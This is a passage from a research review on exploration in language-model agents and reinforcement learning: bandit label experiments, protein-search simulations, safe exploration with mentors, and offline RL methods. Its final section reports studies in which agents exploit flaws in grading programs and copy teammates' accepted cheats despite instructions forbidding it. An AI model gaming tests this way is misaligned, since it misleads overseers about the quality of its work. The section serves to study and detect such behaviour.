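The helpful version gave the most attractive label to the arm with a reward of 75. The misleading version swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. The task was presented as an explicit bandit problem, a choice between fields, or a choice of clothing to recommend. Each combination was run ten times.

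The table shows regret as a share of the maximum, with ranges across the three scenarios. UCB1's regret is 0.15 whatever the labels. It pulls each arm once, for a regret of 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500, and then keeps pulling the best arm.

| Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.15–0.16 | 0.29–0.47 | 0.15 |
| Helpful ranks | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.13–0.15 |
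| Misleading ranks | 0.71–0.90 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Misleading tone | 0.29–0.34 | 0.51–0.90 | 0.15 |
| Misleading general knowledge | 0.28–0.86 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.15–0.56 |

The regret of 1.00 means that OLMo recommended the worst item of clothing in every turn of all ten runs. It chose the item labeled "Highest Reward", received 25, and never tried the one labeled "Lowest Reward", which would have given 75. The label acted as a prior that the designer had not chosen. The rewards of 25 did not contradict this prior because they gave no information about the other items' rewards.

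Helpful action names let a model skip exploration and beat UCB1. An agent can therefore score very well in a test with sensible names and fail when the names mislead. An evaluator can detect this by running the same task with the original names, random codes and shuffled names. An agent that relies on its rewards should do about equally well in all three versions.

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, so the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. This makes no difference to UCB1, since all the indices fall by the same amount. But in the clothing task with misleading ranks, OLMo's regret dropped from 1.00 to 0.38. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models expect rewards on a certain scale. If a model expects a reward near or above zero from an untried arm, negative rewards from the arms it has tried make the untried one look better, as optimistic starting values do.

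OLMo and Qwen could use only 150 tokens of reasoning per turn, while Gemini had no limit, so Gemini's better results may reflect more reasoning rather than a better model. Gemini still had a regret of 0.56 in the clothing task when general knowledge was misleading. Austin and colleagues think this may be because that task was harder.

*Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem in games with unknown rules. Correct assumptions about video games help a model, but if its assumptions are wrong, each action can strengthen the mistaken interpretation.

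### New experiments or repeated ones

A bandit prompt lists the untried options, but in many practical tasks the agent has to think of them itself. The protein simulation by Karim and Keon, introduced earlier for its measures of exploration and selection loss, tests this case. Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20. In each of 15 rounds, the agent orders four measurements of new or previously measured candidates. Each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 7.3 percent of the true value.

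Only the best 7 percent of candidates are usable. If the agent orders any other candidate, the simulator rejects the order and the agent must choose a replacement. After three rejected replacements, the agent loses that measurement. Re-testing a known candidate avoids this risk.

The table shows the results on a computer-generated set of candidates, the best of which was worth 8.762. The last row shows the scripted rule described earlier.

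| Agent | Share of measurements spent re-testing | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

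The first three models chose well among the candidates they had measured, but measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored almost as well as the scripted rule, but in 78 percent of runs it based its final choice on a single reading, which may have been lucky. All five models ended with a worse candidate than the scripted rule, although their final values were almost the same.

To find out why three models re-tested so much, Karim and Keon gave them three kinds of help. A table of each candidate's readings, average and standard error and a description of how the values were built each changed the re-testing share by less than five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates, ranked by a simple statistical model fitted to the agent's own readings, reduced the share by 18 points for Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. The models had therefore been re-testing mainly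 because they lacked promising new candidates.

The list mattered more on data from a real protein. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested only 3.9 different candidates in 60 measurements, and DeepSeek V3.1 tested only 2.4. Their final choices were worth 1.12 and 0.84, compared with 6.09 for the scripted rule. With the list, both values rose by more than three units. The list made no detectable difference to the final choices of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already tested many candidates without it.

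Gemini 3.1 Pro instead needed to repeat more of its measurements. Karim and Keon replayed its runs on the generated candidates and replaced the last round with re-tests of its top three candidates. This recovered about 23 percent of its selection loss. By the last round, it had dozens of candidates that it had measured only once, and four measurements could check only a few of them.

These results do not show what share of a real laboratory's measurements should be repeats. A new protein variant usually costs more to make than a second measurement of an old one, but the simulation assigns both the same cost. The right share also depends on measurement noise. On the real protein data, the best scripted rule used almost no repeats because the top candidates differed by much more than the measurement error.

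### Intending to explore and being able to

An agent may explore too little because it does not see the need, or because it tries and fails to find informative options. Akke, Yang and colleagues separated these two causes in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (2026). Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments from seven datasets in chemistry, protein engineering and materials science. The datasets contained between 301 and 159,129 candidates, and the models had ten rounds of three to ten experiments.

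The models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their reasoning. Another language model scored how strongly this reasoning expressed an intention to explore. These scores did not correlate with how rare the chosen candidates were or how far they lay from earlier ones, and correlated only weakly with how much of the search space they added. The models chose candidates close to those already in the prompt. On average, these choices were less uncertain than those of a greedy rule that used a statistical model.

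Akke and colleagues call this "context-stickiness", and they tested the explanation by removing past results from the prompt. The language models could still learn from those results through a tool that fitted a statistical model to them and suggested candidates. When the language models had both the past results and the tool, their choices moved about halfway towards those of statistical rules that favour uncertain candidates. With the tool alone, they chose candidates about as uncertain as those picked by Thompson sampling, and their stated intentions matched their choices better.

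However, more exploration did not clearly improve the results. Removing the history had mixed effects across the datasets. Searching near known candidates works well when good candidates are close together, but seven datasets were too few to establish when it fails.

The same study found that models changed their beliefs too much in response to new data, whereas the models in the label experiments of *Semantic Bandits* kept a false belief throughout. The two errors can occur together, because an agent can overreact to results from the options it has tried while receiving none from the others. For one chemical reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best *ligand* (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), with or without reasoning and tools.

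Two other studies help locate the failure, though neither isolates its cause. In a document-finding task from *You Know What I Mean* (2026), 70 to 92 percent of the stronger agents' failures happened before the right document had appeared in their search results. Once it had appeared, they selected it 87 to 91 percent of the time. Reducing these early failures requires giving the agents better options to consider. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models in simple grid worlds often represented information about the state and the value of actions more reliably than they acted on it. This resembles the knowing-doing gap in Gemma 2, and fixing it requires a better way for models to choose actions based on what they have computed.

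### Do stronger models do better?

Many of these experiments used small models or limited reasoning. In the protein simulation, the three models that re-tested most did not reason before answering, and the other two used their lowest reasoning setting. Turning reasoning on reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The re-testing share fell from 75 to 69 percent for Opus 4.7 and from 94 to 82 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

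Reasoning also helps in ordinary bandits, but less when the rewards change over time. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) measured *directed exploration*, which means choosing an option because little is known about it. With reasoning, the models reached human levels when the options' average rewards stayed the same, but not when the averages changed and the agent had to keep checking options it had already rejected.

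Larger models can still commit early to one option. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peer agents in each of 50 rounds. One peer answered correctly with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.5. In 30 runs each, GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and it was often the worse one.

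The test was difficult because the peers were so similar. Even an agent that tried each peer 25 times would see the worse one ahead in about one run in five. Choosing the worse peer throughout loses only five correct answers on average. The early commitment is more worrying than this loss, because the same habit would lose more answers over a longer run or with a larger gap between the peers. UCB did not show this pattern and chose the better peer in most rounds.

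The best results come from a newer model, Opus 5. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) asked models to find the highest point of a mathematical function in 120 evaluations. Opus 5 beat a standard statistical optimizer on most of the ten tasks, which were five well-known functions, each in its original form and in a disguised form with rearranged and stretched axes.

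Part of this success came from recall, because Opus 5 recognized some functions from the values it had seen and used what it knew about their shape. On the three functions with more dimensions, it did clearly worse when they were disguised, while the statistical optimizer did about equally well on both forms. The functions also had no noise, so the test does not show whether Opus 5 would repeat measurements sensibly.

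In a second test, Opus 5 searched for molecules with desired properties using 210 evaluations. Its ten best molecules scored 0.596 on average, about the same as those of GenMol, a system trained specifically on molecules. A system that used a language model inside a more elaborate search procedure scored 0.738. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 on 20 of the 23 tasks, so the ability is improving from one model to the next.

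Hu and colleagues got better results when the model kept its whole conversation, including its earlier reasoning, than when it saw only the past results. Akke and colleagues found that removing past results increased exploration. These findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes, the quality of the best candidate and where the model looked. A longer history can improve the model's search within one area while making it less likely to look elsewhere.

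Tests with hidden rules give less consistent results. In *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an agent must discover, for example, how each switch in a network of lights affects the others. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded in 44 percent of tasks, but an agent can fail there through poor planning as well as poor exploration. *Schema* (2026) later tested agents with added tools on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions, and concluded that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments. But *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) found that simple strategies could solve all 25 public games without intelligent exploration, so success in those games is weak evidence that an agent explores intelligently.

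The newest models in these comparisons are Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Hu and colleagues did not test Opus 5 on a noisy bandit, and GPT-6.1 Sol ran with minimal reasoning. The failure rates of Gemma 2 or OLMo are therefore a poor guide to those of the strongest models of late 2026. A designer can measure a model's failure rate directly at little cost. Karim and Keon spent $20.39 on all of GPT-6.1 Sol's runs on the generated candidates.

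### Comparing the remedies

A designer can change the prompt, give the agent better information, or let an algorithm make part of the choice.

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Evidence of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that labels may mislead | Gemini's highest regret fell from 0.56 to 0.18 | OLMo's highest regret fell only from 1.00 to 0.91 |
| The same warning plus an instruction to explore | OLMo's highest regret fell from 1.00 to 0.41 | Raised Qwen's regret from 0 to 0.17 when ranks were helpful |
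| Summary of past results | GPT-4 needed one to explore well in 2024 | Changed re-testing by less than five points in the protein simulation |
| Uncertainty tool | Moved choices about halfway towards statistical rules | Did not reliably improve results |
| List of untried candidates | Reduced re-testing by 18 to 31 points | No clear benefit for models that already tested many candidates |
| Forced trial of every option | Brought the largest Gemma 2 model close to UCB | Impractical with thousands of options |

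**Prompts** to explore work best when there are few options. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) also found that GPT-4 had the lowest regret in small bandits when the prompt told it to explore. With three arms, the agent only has to choose an arm it has not pulled. In the biochemical datasets, it must work out which of up to 159,129 candidates would be informative. Akke and colleagues found that telling the agent to explore in these datasets did not change any measure of exploration.

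An instruction to explore also does not specify when to stop. In *Semantic Bandits*, Gemini already tried every arm in most conditions, and the instruction often increased its regret slightly. *DORA Explorer* (2026) instead controls the timing from outside the model, using a fixed schedule to move the agent from exploration to exploitation, and requires no training. Designers using such a schedule need to know roughly how long the run will last.

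Summaries make the history easier to use but add no options to it. In the farm task with random codes, for example, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.15 when it saw each arm's average and number of pulls, and 0.38 when it saw the raw history. In the protein simulation, the models could already choose well among the candidates they had tested, so a clearer record of the same candidates barely helped.

A list of candidates addresses that problem directly, but its quality depends on the program that makes it. Karim and Keon's list contained only small changes to the agent's three best candidates, so it could not lead the agent straight to a distant region. It also increased selection loss by about 0.1 on the generated candidates, because the models spread their measurements across more candidates. A designer may need to reserve some measurements for repeats.

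The most dependable way to ensure exploration is to have an algorithm choose instead of the model. In the system by Choi and colleagues, an algorithm selects which peer an agent consults. It estimates each peer's value from features of the situation, such as how much the peer's answer differs from the agent's own, and adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB1 does. This improved exploration and task performance. When the agents chose peers themselves, with the same information and an instruction to balance exploration and exploitation, they often did worse than random selection.

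An algorithm that doesn't use the language model's expectations also loses its useful knowledge. Akke and colleagues point to systems that convert these expectations into scores, which a statistical model combines with the data. A language model that is only given an advisory tool may not follow the tool's recommendations, as may have happened with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 and the best ligand. If the scores only lower an option's starting estimate and never exclude it, the algorithm's uncertainty bonus can still lead to a trial.

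## When trying the action could do harm

An uncertainty bonus eventually makes the agent try every option it has not ruled out. This is useful when a bad trial loses only one round's reward, but dangerous when a trial can destroy the agent or injure someone. In the dangerous cases, the agent may have to learn about the action without taking it.

### Why an agent that tries everything gets trapped

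A *trap* is a situation that the agent can't leave. Many guarantees assume that there are no traps. UCRL2's guarantee, for example, requires a finite diameter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that the value of the agent's policy always converges to the best value available from its current position.

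Suppose such an agent has opened a safety valve nine times and never opens it again, although it keeps getting the chance. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There is another computable world that has behaved exactly like the true one so far, but in which a tenth opening brings the maximum reward for ever.
2. The agent's data are the same in both worlds, so it would not open the valve a tenth time in the other world either. Its value there would stay below the best one, which contradicts the guarantee.
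3. The agent must therefore open the valve again, and the same reasoning applies after the tenth opening, the eleventh and so on.
4. If each opening destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n openings is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 1 percent, this is 37 percent after 100 openings and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

The agent avoids destroying itself only if it permanently loses the opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because in the real world almost any useful ability can also be used for self-destruction. The theorem covers any event that the agent's history of actions and observations would reveal, so it can also apply to a bystander's injury.

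The proof assumes that no course of action in the true world brings nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that had found one would have nothing to gain from the valve. But the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling and BayesExp, try everything even then. These two satisfy a weaker guarantee, on the average shortfall over time. For agents of this kind, the theorem shows that either the event happens or regular opportunities for it end.

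The theorem does not specify when the disaster would happen, and it could be long after the agent has stopped operating. The theorem also applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable world. If a designer can rule out some worlds, for example because engineers know what the valve does, the first step of the argument no longer holds.

An agent can also do without the guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable when exploration can be fatal. The agent may miss a better action, but it stops taking risks for a small chance of finding one.

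### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of deferring falls to 0.

Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 percent of steps. It earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward and can still enter a trap if it has generalized wrongly.

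The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, is cautious about its own actions too. At each step, it does the following:

1. Rank the possible worlds by posterior probability, and keep the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold β.
2. For each policy, find its lowest value in any of these worlds. Select the policy for which this worst case is best.
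3. Draw one world and one model of the mentor from the posterior. If the mentor's policy would beat the worst-case value by more than a random margin, let the mentor act. Also let the mentor act if the worst-case value is 0.

Suppose B gives a reward of 0.5 per round in every world, and A is untried. The agent considers three worlds with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in which A's reward per round is 0.9, 0.8 and 0. With β = 0.8, the agent keeps the first two worlds, so A's worst case is 0.8 and the agent tries A. With β = 0.95, it keeps all three, so A's worst case is 0 and the agent stays with B, even though it expects a reward of 0.78 from A. If its probabilities are right, the agent gets 0.28 less reward per round on average than it would by choosing A.

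The mentor can end that loss. If the agent thinks the mentor might choose A, it sometimes hands over control. If the mentor takes A and gets a good reward, the agent rules out the third world and starts taking A itself. If the mentor never takes A, the agent learns this, stops handing over control and never finds out how much reward A gives.

In return, the agent respects precedent. Let E be any event that has not happened yet and that a sufficiently simple program could detect. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

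(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world. The constant c compares this with the prior probability of a copy of the true world in which E brings zero reward for ever. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, a limit of 1 percent requires β = 0.99999.

Experience can't rule out the copy before E happens, just as it can't rule out the punishing world in the dogmatic prior, but here the designer wants that effect. The designer doesn't have to list the dangers in advance, or even be able to describe them.

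The theorem covers beneficial events as well as disasters, so the agent also will not produce an unprecedented cure unless the mentor does so first. The performance guarantee is only that the agent will eventually match the mentor, but the agent can do better by choosing among things the mentor already does. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains over human mentors but give only informal arguments. The method also requires too much computation to use with a rich set of worlds, and its performance guarantee sets no limit on how long the agent needs.

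How often an agent needs to ask a mentor for help depends on how quickly small risks add up. A 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step leaves only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires total regret to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer, whereas ordinary guarantees only require it to grow more slowly than time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking the mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, their algorithm brings both the regret and the rate of questions towards zero.

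### Learning from fixed records

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and takes no actions during training. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) uses this approach because letting an untrained agent act is unacceptable in healthcare. Unlike off-policy evaluation, offline reinforcement learning also searches for a better policy.

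Underestimates are usually the greater danger, because an agent that can act corrects its overestimates by trying the actions but avoids the actions it underestimates. An offline agent doesn't try any actions, so it corrects neither kind of error. Overestimates then become the greater danger, because choosing the action with the highest estimate favors actions the agent has overestimated.

Suppose the records contain one action many times, and the agent correctly values it at 0.6. Ten other actions, each worth 0.5, are absent from the records. The agent's estimates for these ten have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is 0.81 on average. There is a 97.5 percent chance that at least one estimate exceeds 0.6, in which case the agent prefers an action that is worse than the recorded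 one.

An agent that could try the action would soon discover the error, but the offline agent can't try it and so keeps its choice. In a long task, the error also raises the learning targets for earlier steps. If each later step adds an error of 0.31 and the discount factor is 0.9, the total overestimate approaches 3.1.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. In one experiment, they trained a standard algorithm on a million recorded steps of an expert controlling a simulated hopping robot. The new agent soon chose actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew extremely large, and it failed to learn. The algorithm also did badly with a large, varied dataset collected with a lot of random noise.

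They also show that Q-learning, when trained on a fixed set of records, finds the best policy for an imaginary world in which every unrecorded action ends the task and gives a reward equal to the starting value the designer chose for it. The optimistic starting values that make an active agent explore would therefore make an offline agent choose actions for which it has no evidence.

### Two ways to stay close to the records

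**Batch-constrained Q-learning** limits the agent to actions like those recorded in similar situations. A generative model proposes these actions, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. The method also trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate for the next state, which makes unfamiliar states less attractive. For small problems without randomness, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a version of the method does at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that produced the records. In the example above, the agent would take the recorded action and get 0.6.

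**Conservative Q-learning**, or CQL, lets the agent consider every action but lowers the estimates of those the records don't support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add this penalty to the usual training loss, averaged over recorded states s:

α [ ln Σ_a e^(Q(s,a)) − average of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions ].

Q(s,a) is the estimate for action a, and α sets the strength. Training lowers the first term, which depends most on the highest estimates, and raises the estimates for recorded actions.

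Suppose the recorded action has an estimate of 0.6 and two untried actions have estimates of 0.8 and 0.4. With α = 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, one update to a table of these estimates changes them to 0.73, 0.72 and 0.35, so the recorded action now ranks first. In later updates, the ordinary loss pulls the recorded action's estimate back towards 0.6. The data contain no outcomes for the untried actions, so their estimates continue to fall.

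If α is large enough, the learned value of the agent's policy as a whole is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, though the estimates for individual actions can still be too high. A smaller α is enough when the dataset is larger, because there is less sampling error to offset.

Both methods protect the agent but can also keep it from taking good actions. If one of the ten untried actions were actually worth 0.9, batch-constrained learning would exclude it and CQL would lower its estimated value. By design, these methods create the kind of false low estimate that exploration normally corrects, and only new evidence can show which low estimates are wrong.

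### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a third approach, *in-sample learning*, which learns by evaluating only actions that appear in the records. It also recommends comparing every offline method with *behavior cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions. If a more elaborate method can't beat imitation, the records may not contain enough information to improve on the recorded actions.

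Many methods do not reliably pass this test. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) compared ten algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC, which keeps the policy close to the records, performed best on five datasets at some point in the comparison, and IQL, an in-sample method, performed best on four. Three methods that learned a model of the environment did worse than imitation on every dataset except those for simulated walking and running. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their combined algorithm because they judged its performance too poor to justify its complexity.

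They also found that in many papers, researchers tune settings by running candidate policies in the real environment, often without reporting how many trials this took. Offline learning is supposed to avoid such trials, so published scores can overstate what a hospital or factory could achieve. A few real trials can even lead to a worse choice of policy. On one dataset, some mediocre policies occasionally scored higher than any of the reliably good ones, and a short test tended to select them.

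More data does not solve every problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested four standard methods on four difficult robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. All four methods failed completely at the task of arranging eight cubes. The records covered the necessary actions, so missing evidence did not cause the failure. Methods that shortened the chain of estimates did much better.

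Researchers also disagree about how pessimistic an offline agent should be. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that too much conservatism can prevent improvement, and propose a milder form. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a Bayesian approach instead. CQL remains in use where one rare mistake can do serious harm. *SeqRoute* (2026) applies CQL to a system that sends requests to different language models on a fixed budget. The records contain few cases of the system calling its most expensive model when little money is left, and overestimating the value of that action could exhaust the budget.

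Other recent work adds a little new evidence to the recorded data. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) extends CQL by occasionally asking an oracle which action is better. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a limited number of real trials and uses them both to choose among policies trained offline and to improve them.

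### Getting evidence without the full risk

Cohen and colleagues' review of safe exploration covers simulation, limits on exploration and several ways of using a teacher. The table adds small trials and the records of other agents.

| Source of evidence | What it offers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Thousands of harmless failures | Omits dangers its designers did not know about |
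| Constrained exploration | Trials the agent can probably undo, or that lead to familiar situations | Depends on a correct judgment of what is reversible or similar |
| Small reversible trial | Real results at low cost | Misses harm that appears only at full scale or after a delay |
| Human advice | Knowledge that is not in the agent's data | The adviser may not recognize an unfamiliar danger |
| Other agents' experience | Results that someone else has already paid for | Conditions may differ, and it may teach unwanted behavior |

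Direct testing is impractical when the harm is rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that an action causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a disaster. A simulator can run that many, but the result is reliable only if the simulator models the danger accurately. It is sensible to look for failures in the simulator first, then run small real trials to check whether it predicts their results. A system that controls a chemical plant might change a temperature by one degree and compare the response with the prediction. This does little to test the simulator's predictions about a reaction that runs away only above some threshold.

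A human can advise an agent by blocking its dangerous actions or by choosing actions for it. Blocking interferes little with an agent that otherwise works well. But Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it would never occur to them, and so may not recognize it when an agent begins it. In such cases, a mentor who chooses the actions is safer than a supervisor who only blocks them.

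### When optimism is the better error

Optimism helps only if the agent then tries the action, the trial can correct the estimate, and the agent can recover from a bad result. A website comparing two page designs usually meets all three conditions. An offline agent can't try the action, so it learns nothing from an optimistic error. An agent near a trap can try the action, but it can't recover if the action leads into the trap.

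Between these cases, the designer can compare the two risks. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 earns a sure 0.5 per round, worth 50 in total. An untried action has a 5 percent chance of paying 1 for ever, worth 100. With probability d, trying it ends all future reward, and otherwise the agent loses one round and returns to its old action, which is then worth 49.5. The trial is worth making if

0.05 × 100 + (0.95 − d) × 49.5 > 50,

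or d < 4.1 percent. A patient agent that maximizes expected reward would therefore accept a 4 percent chance of destroying itself. An agent that took 20 such risks would survive all of them only 44 percent of the time.

This calculation includes only the agent's own reward. If the action harms patients or bystanders and the reward does not fully include that harm, the true limit on d is lower. When nobody can estimate d and the harm would be permanent, it is better to err toward pessimism. The designer should then plan for a mentor or simulator to recover some of the opportunities that pessimism misses.

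### Unwanted actions that nobody has discovered

An agent can also fail to discover an action that its designer does not want, such as a way to cheat on a test. The records then look reassuring, but they contain no evidence about what the agent would do if it learned that the action worked.

Suppose an agent finds a flaw in its grading program once in 10,000 runs. An evaluation of 100 runs will miss the flaw 99 percent of the time, but 100,000 runs after release will produce about ten discoveries. If agents share their work, one discovery may be enough for others to learn of the flaw. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the grading, and others learned of it from a shared library.

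*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of spread by giving agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited special treatment of the tests and told agents to report a problem they could not solve as specified. Working alone, 7 percent of agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated to pass the test. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

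The study does not separate a change of belief from imitation, though the result looks like an agent correcting a false belief that cheating goes unrewarded. An accepted cheat gives the agent a method, evidence that it works, a sign that the group tolerates it, and an example to copy. The study mainly measured whether agents cheated, which does not show how much reward they expected from cheating.

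Some other experiments suggest that beliefs matter. Single agents with no cheat to copy received one extra sentence saying that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests. Thirty of these 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and no such sentence. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

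Other results fit imitation or the use of a newly learned method. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Anonymous code containing a working cheat raised cheating among single agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Vaid considers both permission and the supply of a method as explanations. An experimenter could separate belief from imitation more clearly by asking agents how likely a cheat is to be accepted, and by telling some of them that a cheat succeeded without showing them its code.

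An agent that discovers an exploit does not always use it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. An evaluator can test whether discovery leads to use by placing a known exploit in a sealed test environment and comparing agents that have seen it succeed with agents that have not. If neither group uses the exploit, that is much better evidence of restraint than a record in which it never appeared.

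The same test is worth repeating after any training that makes an agent explore more widely, because an agent using novelty bonuses and varied strategies can find cheats as well as good solutions. For shared systems, Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that cheats are not recorded as successes.
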